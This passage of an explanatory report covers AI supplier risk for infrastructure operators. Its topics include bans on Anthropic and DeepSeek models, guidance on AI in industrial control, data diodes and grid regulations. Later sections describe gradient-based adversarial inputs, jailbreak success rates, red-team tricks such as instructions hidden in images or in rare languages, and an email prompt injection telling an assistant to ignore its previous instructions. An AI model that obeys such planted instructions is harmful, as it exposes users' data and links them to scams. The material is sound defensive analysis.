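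By the same reasoning, according to National Law Review, a software company that can suspend a customer for not paying could "deny" the government its product, and a developer that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product. Anthropic's rival OpenAI also sets limits. Its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon agreed to those terms, so the ruling seems to leave officials wide discretion over which supplier's limits they treat as a danger.

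The law requires an agency head to find that an exclusion is necessary, and the exclusion applies only to that agency's purchases and its contractors' work on them. It does not bind a private utility with no federal contracts.

A contractor may find it hard to tell what the exclusion covers. National Law Review asks whether it extends to an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a military contract. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises that contractors don't have to remove anything until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But the Pentagon has asked contractors to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. To answer truthfully, a company needs to know which models its vendors use, which an up-to-date AI bill of materials would list.

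### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments that restrict Chinese models worry that the suppliers would have to comply with demands from the Chinese government, whereas the Pentagon objected that Anthropic might refuse demands from its own.

The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model became popular worldwide in January 2025. Within weeks, Texas barred DeepSeek from state devices, Australia ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek products from government systems, and Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April.

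These measures mostly targeted DeepSeek's own app and online service. Anyone can download R1's weights, and other companies host the model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that its employees could not use the DeepSeek app, although Microsoft offered R1 on its own cloud. Banning the app while offering the model is consistent if the main worry is where the data goes.

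DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that it stored users' information in China. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the app had also sent the text of users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. People outside government could have obtained users' data too, because in January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database, including chat histories, open to anyone on the internet.

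Behaviour built into the weights is a separate worry. CrowdStrike, another security company, tested for it in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) by downloading R1 and asking it to write programs. With neutral requests, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27% when the request mentioned that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. It did not conclude that anybody had planted the behaviour, but a buyer would get the flawed code whether or not it was deliberate.

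Weak resistance to misuse is a different risk because the harm comes from the person giving the instructions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, measured this resistance in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also planted hostile instructions in material that AI agents read while working. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them, and in simulations some sent out users' passwords.

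CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad, so independent results are useful. Cisco's *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several models with 50 harmful prompts. R1 failed to block any of them. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model with downloadable weights, failed to block 96%, and OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26%. Weak safeguards are therefore not unique to Chinese models, and a ban by country would be a poor substitute for testing. All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and a buyer would need to test newer ones.

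Running downloaded weights on its own machines would remove the utility's worry about data going abroad, as long as those machines can't send data out. It would also stop the maker from changing or withdrawing that copy. Any behaviour built into the weights would remain. The model might also be easier to misuse, because the utility would lose any filters a hosting company puts around it and would have to supply its own.

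### Nineteen days without two models

According to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12, 2026. Export controls restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners. The order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and the models became available again on July 1.

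Customers who lost the model could only have prepared for the loss. Security checks on the supplier could not have protected them, because the model worked and no attacker had compromised it. A contract clause requiring 30 days' notice of changes would not have helped either, because a supplier can't keep a promise once the government makes it illegal to do so.

The February ban had already shown that organisations might have little time to replace a banned supplier. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An organisation that starts this work only after an order arrives has to do it while its services are failing. The Pentagon gave itself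 more time, allowing 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

A customer that depended on Fable 5 in June needed a substitute and a list of everything that used the model, including other vendors' products. An older Claude model might have been enough, since the controls named only two models, but not for a federal agency in February, when the ban covered everything Anthropic made. A model from another company would work in both cases. If that company is also American, a similar order could cut off its model too, so a customer abroad has a reason to keep an approved open-weight model on its own machines, even a weaker one.

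Besides opening an account with a second provider, the utility would need to have vetted that provider, signed a contract, adjusted its prompts and filters to the new model, and run its test questions. If the first supplier's software also built the assistant's search index, the utility would need a second index ready.

A gateway such as LiteLLM can redirect requests within minutes, but it should switch only to models the utility has approved. Otherwise an outage could send customers' conversations to a company that nobody has checked. The utility could also send a small share of everyday questions to the substitute to check that it still works. Many organizations may want the same substitute on the same day, so it may be worth paying to reserve capacity for an essential service.

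The utility should decide in advance which functions can wait. If the assistant answers 600 questions a day and a clerk can answer 60, replacing it would take ten extra clerks for nearly three weeks, which few utilities could arrange at a day's notice. The utility might instead reserve its staff for reports of burst pipes and let billing questions wait.

When the original model returns, the utility should repeat its tests before switching back.

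## AI in industrial control systems and the 2025 joint principles

Operational technology (OT) refers to computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and switches. A water utility that loses its chat assistant for nineteen days can let billing questions wait, but it can't leave its pumps off for that long. Equipment makers now sell some OT with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work.

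### Why a plant is unlike an office

A pump controller may stay in service for decades, far longer than an office laptop. Many older controllers accept commands from any machine that can reach them, because their designers assumed that only plant staff would have access. Laptops can be updated overnight, but updating a controller may mean stopping the pumps, so a plant may wait months to fix a known flaw. Plant owners therefore rely heavily on keeping outsiders off the network.

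Mistakes also have physical effects. If a valve closes too quickly, the moving water creates a pressure wave that can burst a pipe, and restoring a backup won't mend the pipe. Even the response to a break-in can do damage. A bank can lock an account at the first sign of misuse, but a water company that does the same to a pump controller may leave a town without water.

On December 3, 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives advice on using AI in industrial control systems. CISA and Australia's cyber security centre wrote it, and the other agencies came from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

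The agencies divide a plant into levels. Level 0 is the sensors and motors, Level 1 the controllers that run them, Level 2 the screens staff use to supervise one process, and Level 3 the systems that cover a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business network. Models that predict faults typically work at Levels 0 to 3. Language models usually stay on the business network, sometimes using data copied out of the plant.

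### What the agencies ask of buyers and suppliers

The agencies want buyers to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. In their fictional example, a buyer wants an AI system that predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The buyer sets targets before choosing a product: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs, a 10% improvement in overall effectiveness and few false alarms. Such targets make it easier to reject a product that doesn't help. The only risk the example lists is replacing equipment too early, but for a water utility, a missed failure would usually be worse.

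The agencies want buyers to demand a software bill of materials, a statement of where any model in the product runs, and a contract that obliges the supplier to explain every AI feature. They also want rules on how the supplier uses the plant's data. Buyers should ask whether the product can work on site or without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, and the operator should control when AI features are on or off.

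One demand that goes beyond ordinary vendor vetting is that the supplier tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A normal security notice covers flaws that an attacker could exploit. But a model can give dangerous advice without an attacker or a flaw in its code, so a supplier with an ordinary contract might not have to warn anyone.

The agencies are most cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They want a person involved in the AI's decisions and a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant.

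The principles are expert judgement and include no measurements of how much each step helps. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly fit office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that plants require.

### Buying a pump-failure predictor

Suppose the water utility has 120 pumps, and an equipment maker offers a service that predicts failures 30 days ahead from each pump's vibration, temperature and electric current. The maker built the model but runs it on a cloud company's computers, so the cloud company is a fourth party to the utility.

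Before signing, the utility should settle the usual terms on fourth parties, data storage, bills of materials and limits on training. It should also ask the maker for:

- the model's results on similar pumps, with missed failures and false alarms counted separately
- a warning whenever the maker learns that the model gives bad advice, whatever the cause
- a way to switch off the predictions while the pumps and their controllers keep running
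- a copy of all past readings and predictions if the utility leaves

The maker may have a good reason to resist strict limits on training, because a model that learns from many customers' pumps will probably predict failures better. If two of the utility's pumps fail each month, the utility supplies only 24 examples a year. A reasonable compromise would let the maker train on vibration readings with station names removed.

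The utility should be stricter with other data. The agencies warn that flow and pressure readings can reveal how a plant operates, and that a model may retain them long after they were taken. They consider network diagrams and control logic, which the predictor does not need, even more valuable to an attacker.

### Getting data out without a route back in

The agencies prefer that the plant push its data out, so that the AI service has no standing connection into the plant. The cheapest way is a firewall that permits only outgoing connections. But most outgoing connections also carry replies, so an attacker who controlled the outside server could send back data that exploits a flaw in the plant's software.

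A data diode closes that gap. It sends light down a fibre from a transmitter on the plant's side to a receiver on the other side, and no hardware exists to send anything the other way. The utility's readings could travel as follows:

1. Every ten minutes, the plant's data recorder copies the chosen readings to a sending computer.
2. The sending computer passes them through the diode to a holding computer, which sits between the plant and the office network.
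3. The holding computer checks their format, logs them and forwards them to the maker's cloud.
4. The prediction appears on a screen in the maintenance office, where an engineer decides what to do about it.

The sending computer can't confirm that its data arrived, so it should number each batch, and the holding computer should raise an alarm when a number is missing. The maker also can't update anything inside the plant over this link, so a technician has to scan updates and then bring them in by hand.

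An attacker who altered the model could still disrupt the pumps by misleading staff. If the model falsely predicted that every pump at a station was about to fail, the utility might take them all out of service and cause the outage itself. The utility could prevent this with a rule that staff never take more than one pump per station out of service based on a prediction alone.

### When the model changes, fails or disappears

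The maker may propose a new version of the model, but a named engineer at the utility should approve it. The contract should bar the cloud company from changing the model but let it install security updates on its servers. The engineer can run each new version on stored readings from past failures, then compare it with the old one for a month before relying on it. The utility needs to tell the maker about changes such as a new type of pump or a different pumping schedule, because they can make the model less accurate.

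The model will sometimes be wrong even if nobody tampers with it. The agencies advise operators to compare false alarms with how often real faults occur. If the model catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy pumps each month, it will produce about six false alarms and fewer than two correct ones a month. Roughly three out of four warnings will be false, so an engineer should inspect a flagged pump before dismantling it. The model will also miss a failure about once every five months, so the utility still needs routine inspections.

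The operator should decide in advance when to stop using the failure predictor, for example after two missed failures in three months. The agencies recommend such thresholds for returning to a system without AI.

Losing the connection for a few days matters little if the model predicts 30 days ahead. The screen should show when the last readings arrived so that operators don't mistake an old "healthy" result for a current one. If the outage lasts, the utility returns to servicing pumps at fixed intervals. The switches that stop an overheating or badly shaking pump have to act within seconds, so they should be in the local controller and work without the model.

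The utility should permanently keep a monthly manual inspection, in which a technician visits every station with a handheld vibration meter, checks temperatures, listens to the pumps and compares the results with written limits. The technician has authority to stop a pump and start the standby from the local panel. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose such skills, and suggest training people to check its output with other instruments and their own senses. The utility could also switch off the prediction screen for a week twice a year to see whether the work continues.

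### Attacks on infrastructure and the FBI's warning

There appears to be no well-documented case in which a supplier's AI component harmed an infrastructure operator. The joint principles cite none. The LiteLLM, TanStack and Drift attackers stole passwords and records, but there is no sign that they disturbed equipment. A case could have gone unnoticed, though, because if an AI component failed to predict that a pump would break, investigators might attribute the break to wear.

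Attacks on conventional equipment are better documented. In April 2026, US agencies warned of a campaign against internet-exposed programmable controllers, including some in energy and water. Digital Watch's *US agencies warn of cyber intrusions into critical infrastructure systems* reports that the agencies linked the campaign to groups associated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In August, CISA published advice on finding and removing such internet connections. *Feds' Guidance on Reducing Internet Exposure* (gHale, 2026) cites more than 100 water and wastewater systems as an example of easy targets.

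On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against organisations in "multiple critical infrastructure sectors" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The attackers use programs that plan and carry out break-ins with little human help. A person sets a goal, and the program divides it into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and picks the next move, often against many targets at once (The Hacker News, 2026, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*).

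The FBI wants organisations to review internet-facing applications, self-service portals, cloud systems, and systems connected to suppliers and business partners, according to CircleID's *FBI Calls for Faster Cyber Defenses as AI Accelerates Attacks*. Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026) reports that the attackers combine several small configuration mistakes to gain administrator privileges. One of the programs they use is ARTEX, a free security-testing tool released in July 2026.

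An earlier FBI notice, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), lists energy among the targeted sectors and warns that attackers can break into a weaker supplier and use its trusted connection to enter a larger customer's network. In its main example, the attackers went through ConnectWise to reach the company's cloud backup customers. The FBI describes access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but Microsoft, according to The Hacker News, describes attempts to sign in to that many, so the number of successful break-ins may have been much smaller.

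The December warning doesn't name any victims or give the number of incidents. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools, some at infrastructure operators, but it didn't distinguish attempts from successful break-ins.

All the routes on the FBI's list run through office or cloud systems. At the utility, they would include the pump maker's support portal, the maintenance screen and the cloud account that receives the readings. An attacker who took over the cloud account could read the data and falsify predictions, but couldn't send a command back through the diode.

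The FBI also advises organisations to rank flaws by the access each would give an attacker, since several minor ones can add up to a serious break-in. By that measure, the utility should fix a small flaw in the holding computer before a severe one in an isolated office machine. The FBI also wants systems to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the action afterwards. The utility can safely do this for the maker's accounts and the holding computer, but an operator should decide whether to isolate a pump controller, because doing so automatically could cause an outage.

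### Which rules are binding

According to their disclaimer, following the joint principles is entirely voluntary. The binding rules are older and worded more generally, so how far they apply to an AI product often depends on how the supplier delivers it.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Since when | Model inside a product | Dataset alone | Hosted AI service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-013 (North American grid) | Operators of high- and medium-impact grid systems | October 1, 2020, in the US | Yes, as software | No | Unclear, and probably not for long-range forecasts |
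| CIP-003-9 (North American grid) | Operators of low-impact grid systems | April 1, 2026, in the US | No supplier check | No | Only its remote connection to the plant |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Mostly medium and large operators in listed sectors | October 18, 2024, through national laws | Yes, as part of the operator's systems | Yes, if operations use it | Yes, through duties concerning direct suppliers |
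| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Mainly manufacturers selling in the EU | Reporting since September 11, 2026; most duties from December 11, 2027 | Yes | No | Yes, if the maker is responsible for it and the product needs it |

CIP-013 is a NERC reliability standard for the North American grid. Inside Privacy's *FERC Approves New Cybersecurity Standards for Supply Chain Risk Management* describes the original standards as covering hardware, software and services for industrial control systems. Operators must have a plan for managing supplier risks, but FERC, the US energy regulator, noted that CIP-013 requires no specific controls. The plan also didn't have to cover contracts already in effect when the standard began. Energy Central's *FERC orders major changes in CIP-013* criticises this exemption because the most important contracts for control equipment usually run for several years.

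The water utility is outside CIP-013, which applies only to the grid. If a power company bought the same predictor for a generator's cooling pumps, it would have to work out whether the service counted as part of a grid control system. NERC's definition depends on whether losing or misusing a device would harm the grid within 15 minutes. A 30-day forecast would probably not meet that test, but a model inside a controller might.

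NERC's *CIP-013-3* (2024), a final draft of a later version, excludes operators that have only low-impact systems. Those operators come under CIP-003-9, which FERC approved in March 2023. Inside Privacy's *FERC Approves New Cybersecurity Requirements for Low Impact Bulk Electric* explains that they need a way to detect malicious communications over suppliers' remote connections. This would cover a hosted model with a connection into the plant, because the rule applies to the connection whether a person or a program is using it.

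FERC's *Order No. 912* (2025) gave NERC until March 2027 to close gaps in the grid's supply-chain standards, and NERC (2026) is working on stronger requirements for identifying and reassessing suppliers' risks. Existing rules can also affect AI indirectly. The consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026) reports that FERC's auditors raised the issue of AI tools' access under CIP-004-7, which governs access to grid systems and sensitive information about them.

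An executive order of August 26, 2026, restricts foreign-produced equipment for the high-voltage grid. The order also covers software and suppliers' remote access, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* (2026), and it doesn't exempt equipment already installed. In September the Energy Department was still asking the industry how to define "foreign-produced", according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), so it is unclear how the order would treat an AI model trained abroad.

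In the EU, NIS2 would cover the water utility if it had at least 50 staff or exceeded the directive's financial threshold of €10 million. The directive requires operators to manage the security of the systems and data they use to provide their services, and of their relationships with direct suppliers. The pump maker is a direct supplier, but the maker's cloud company is not, so the utility would have to deal with the cloud company through its contract with the maker. Many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for putting the directive into national law, and a utility's duties start with its own country's law.

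The Cyber Resilience Act puts most of its duties on the manufacturer. It covers hardware and software products, along with any remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, provided the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for it. If the maker sold the pump controller with failure prediction as a feature, the act would cover the hosted model, even though it runs on another company's computers. The act would not cover an independent AI service that the utility rented separately. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but they don't have to meet the act's main security requirements until December 2027.

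### The problem for small utilities

A utility with a dozen employees may have nobody who can read a bill of materials, and a large equipment maker has little reason to rewrite a contract for such a small customer. NIS2 exempts most small operators, and CIP-013 exempts those with only low-impact systems. The exemptions spare these operators paperwork, but they also leave them unable to tell a supplier that the law requires it to provide the information they want.

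One remedy is for an industry association or a group of utilities to assess a supplier once and share the results with all its members. The North American Transmission Forum, a group of grid companies, publishes a common questionnaire for this reason, and the NIS2 directive lets EU authorities assess critical supply chains jointly. A group can also negotiate one contract for all its members, which gives the supplier more to lose by refusing.

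A mistake in a shared assessment affects every member, and the Drift breach showed how many customers can approve the same vulnerable vendor. A shared assessment also covers only the supplier, so somebody still has to check how each utility has connected the product to its plant.

Product rules such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act help more, because manufacturers must meet the same requirements for every customer, large or small. But most of these requirements don't take effect until the end of 2027, and they protect a utility outside the EU only if the manufacturer sells the same version everywhere.

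In the meantime, a small utility can take the most useful precautions without the supplier's agreement. It can keep the monthly inspections and local safety switches, and decline any product that requires a connection into the plant. It may not need a data diode either, because some makers sell battery-powered vibration sensors that clip onto a pump and send readings over their own mobile connection. Such a sensor has no link to the pump's controller, so an attacker who took over the sensor or the model behind it could send the utility false readings but not operate the pump.

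## Whether attackers use simple or sophisticated routes

A small utility that relies on inspections, limited connections and supplier checks assumes that most attackers take easy routes. The cases of 2025 and 2026 support that assumption, but they are a few incidents that became public, some only because an attacker made a mistake. Research on attackers' habits and yearly breach counts offer a broader test.

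### What a crafted-input attack needs

Crafted-input attacks, such as the altered school bus that a classifier labelled an ostrich, depend on knowing which changes to an input will raise the model's error. For a picture, an attacker with the model's weights can calculate how the error changes as each pixel gets lighter or darker. Mathematicians call this set of slopes the gradient. Smith and Ingram describe a well-known recipe, the fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raises the error:

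x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, L the model's error, ∇ₓL the gradient and ε the size of the change. Each pixel has little effect on its own, but the effects add up. For example, a very simple model might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 or −0.01 and sum the results. Changing every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, can shift the total by 2, which may be enough to reverse the decision.

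An attacker without the weights can send the model many slightly different inputs and use the answers to find where its decision changes. The attacker can also work out an input that fools a similar model and hope that it fools the target too. Renting a model from a provider that keeps the weights secret gives a company some protection against these attacks, but running a downloadable model does not, because attackers can download the same one.

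### What the studies counted

Researchers have questioned the importance of these attacks since at least 2020, when *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* argued that attackers had other methods and that it was unclear how the usual research assumptions applied to deployed systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) made a similar argument, drawing on three case studies from large companies, a review of recent papers from leading conferences, and 100 phishing pages (fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords) that had evaded a detector based on machine learning. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

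That is direct evidence of what attackers did, but it comes from 100 pages and covers only phishing. A phishing page also has to fool a person, which limits how strange it can look.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the attacks in research papers would be possible in real companies. They anonymously surveyed 271 people who work with AI, asking, for example, whether outsiders could access the training data or query the model. Each of the six attacks they considered, including poisoning, backdoors and crafted inputs, was possible in some companies. But researchers often assumed that an attacker could alter a large share of the training data or send the model a very large number of queries, and few companies allowed either.

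The survey measured opportunity, so it can't show how often anyone attacks. Its results on poisoning are also less reassuring than they were in 2023, because the later 250-document experiment found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier reports of real attacks through poisoning and through altered inputs, so readers shouldn't take the title of the Apruzzese paper to mean that attackers leave models alone.

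Microsoft's red team, whose members attack the company's products to find weaknesses, had tested more than 100 AI products in over 80 operations by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that basic methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers put the instructions on an image. The team recommends testing simple methods first because real attackers are more likely to try them.

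This judgement comes from long experience, but the testers chose which methods to try, so it is better evidence of what works against AI products than of what criminals do.

In August 2025, Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States reviewed academic papers, published demonstrations and their own experience. They did not count incidents, and their view that conventional intrusion is often more practical assumes that the attacker already has access. Suppose an attacker wants the water utility's failure predictor to report that a worn pump is healthy. They could calculate tiny changes to thousands of vibration readings, but they would have to break into the data link to insert them. With that access, they could more easily replace the readings with last month's.

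Some attackers have no access to the system and can only show something to its camera, such as a doctored road sign. A crafted input may be the only method available to them.

These works are also less independent than they seem. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Apruzzese and colleagues in support of the point, as do Smith and Ingram. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it too relies on earlier work by Apruzzese. It adds that outsiders rarely have a detector's weights or permission to query it, and that most defences against such attacks require a lot of resources for the little they achieve there. Those reasons are persuasive for intrusion detectors, but they are not evidence from a new search for cases.

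### Breach figures for 2026

The largest recent count is the 2026 report by the American telecommunications company Verizon, which covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). Third parties played a part in 48% of them, up from 30% a year earlier. The 2025 edition had already reported a doubling from 15% to 30%, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

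Verizon defines third-party involvement broadly. According to TechTarget, the figure includes break-ins at a vendor that holds a customer's data and attacks through a flaw in a vendor's product. If a company leaves a purchased firewall without updates for months and attackers break in through it, the incident can therefore count as a third-party breach. Prompt updating would have protected that company, but a questionnaire about the firewall's maker probably would not have. The 48% therefore measures how often suppliers and their products are part of the problem, and is weak evidence of how many breaches better vetting would have stopped.

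Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common entry point for the first time in the report's 19 years. The data is from 2025, before the newest AI models were released.

IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% (at least 120) reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). If those percentages refer to the organisations with AI breaches, each represents only about 33 organisations.

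These are ordinary weaknesses in the systems around a model, but together they account for at most 54% of the AI breaches. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) also gives an average cost of $6 million for breaches by model inversion (reconstructing private training data from a model's answers), so some organisations do report attacks on the model itself.

A year earlier, only 13% of organisations in IBM's study had reported a breach involving their AI. Of those, 97% lacked proper access controls for it, according to the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). It would be easier to judge how strongly this supports access controls if we knew how many organisations without an AI breach also lacked them, because the 97% would be unsurprising if nearly all of them did.

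British figures also suggest that attackers mostly use simple routes. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports a National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services. None of these methods requires computing a model's gradients. However, an attack on a public-facing application may use a flaw that has been known for years or one that only an expert could find, so the figure is weaker evidence of the attackers' skill.

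### The British statement on AI-assisted attacks

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's conclusion that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good security practice. The agents looked for default or leaked passwords, poorly protected interfaces and misconfigured cloud systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. They found no new kinds of weakness.

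The NCSC is well placed to make this judgement because organisations in many sectors report incidents to it. But it can't assess attacks that nobody detected, and keeping a control working on every machine is harder than saying it could have prevented an attack. Good practice also covers far more than suppliers. The agency's eight-point plan includes finding out which systems are exposed to the internet, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting false credentials that raise an alarm when used.

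The NCSC warned that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes, which makes small oversights more dangerous. LiteLLM's exposed master key stayed valid for months, far longer than such a search would take.

### Attacks that nobody notices

Investigators can count only the attacks they find, and crude ones are easier to find. The NCSC describes the AI-assisted attacks as noisy and warns that future tools may be quieter. Suppose investigators find half of all crude attacks but only one in twenty sophisticated ones. If their records contain 95 crude attacks and five sophisticated ones, the true numbers are 190 and 100, and sophisticated attacks make up about a third of the total instead of 5%. Nobody knows the real detection rates. An intruder who stays hidden for a year may also do more damage than many who are found sooner.

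Some of the evidence mostly avoids this bias. Microsoft's testers knew about every attack they tried, including those that triggered no alarm. The 100 phishing pages had all evaded the detector, although someone had to identify them afterwards.

Attackers also have an economic reason to prefer simple attacks. Grosse and colleagues point out that an attacker will only go ahead if the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. Somebody who can log in with a stolen password has little reason to spend weeks on a subtler method. But this reasoning gets weaker once an organisation has closed the easy routes, so well-defended organisations should take less reassurance from it.

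### Instructions hidden in documents

A stranger's email can contain instructions that a model follows, as can a sentence planted in a help page. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer emails that person hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link. The person trusts the summary and clicks the link.

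Supplier controls would do almost nothing to stop this attack, because the email comes from a stranger and the model, the connector and the cloud service may all be exactly as their makers intended. The attack also doesn't need much skill. In one Microsoft operation, the testers wrote all their prompts by hand. They got the model to reveal the names of internal functions by writing in a language that was scarce in its training data, then used hidden instructions to make it write a program that ran those functions and sent out private data.

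ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that in May 2025 the NCSC listed both hidden instructions and supply-chain attacks as ways an attacker could move from an AI system into the systems around it.

This objection is correct. Hidden instructions support the view that attackers don't need mathematics, but any plan that consists only of supplier checks leaves a serious gap in protection against them. The best protection is to limit what an assistant can do after it reads outside text. If the utility's assistant summarises customers' complaints, it should not also be able to send email or open other customers' accounts.

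Supplier management helps a little. A buyer can plant a harmless instruction in a test document to see whether the product obeys it, and ask how quickly the vendor fixes such problems. Smith and Ingram mention a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let a document make the assistant leak data. Customers could restrict which documents Copilot read, but they needed Microsoft to fix the flaw.

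### Is this supply-chain management at all?

Many of the controls that stopped, or could have stopped, the attacks in these cases are general security measures. Okta kept the Drift intruder out by restricting which internet addresses could connect, and LiteLLM could have prevented the October attack by cancelling a key. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from CIS, a non-profit that publishes security standards, recommends three groups of controls against third-party breaches: managing accounts, controlling access and managing service providers. Only the last is specifically about suppliers. CIS also reports, from Verizon's data, that 83% of incidents in which intruders gained extra permissions involved no software flaw, and it attributes many of these to configuration mistakes and excessive permissions.

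The overlap depends partly on how supply-chain risk management is defined. It includes limiting the damage when a supplier fails, so restricting a vendor's token clearly belongs to it. Requiring employees to use stronger logins would be worthwhile even if the organisation had no suppliers, so counting the benefit as a success for supplier management would be misleading.

The distinction matters when different departments control the money. If the purchasing department pays for questionnaires and certificates while nobody has time to review what each vendor's access token can reach, the organisation may be neglecting the more useful half of the work. British ministers combined both halves in an April 2026 letter to businesses, described in Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. They wrote that most successful attacks still exploit simple weaknesses such as old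 software and weak passwords, and advised companies to meet the government's basic Cyber Essentials standard and apply it across their supply chains.

### State hackers who come through suppliers

An elite group carried out the best-known supply-chain attack. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers working for Russian intelligence had inserted code into updates of network-management software made by the American company SolarWinds. The company signed the updates, and thousands of customers installed them, including US government agencies. Checking the signature or waiting three days to install the updates would not have helped, because the signature was valid and the malicious updates had been available for months before they were discovered.

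Critical infrastructure operators have particular reason to worry about such groups. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting UK infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, and that it believed about 75% were linked to states (RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*).

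That percentage describes who the attackers were, though, and state hackers don't have to use rare skills. Martin notes that, according to the FBI, both state-sponsored groups and criminals use ARTEX, which looks for familiar weaknesses. A water company with a default password on its maintenance portal is exposed to both kinds of attacker.

Controls that depend on the supplier being honest and competent are likely to fail against an operation like the one at SolarWinds, but limits on the product can still work. The malicious code in the updates had to contact the attackers' servers for instructions, and a machine that could connect only to a short list of approved addresses would not have reached them. Restricting connections takes little effort compared with inspecting every update, but an elite group that encountered the restriction might look for another way in.

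### Cheaper skill

The newest evidence is the least favourable to the claim. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a test in which AI models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network had strong protections, including a dedicated machine for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords for its systems, and had to take control of the Windows machines in the company's research department.

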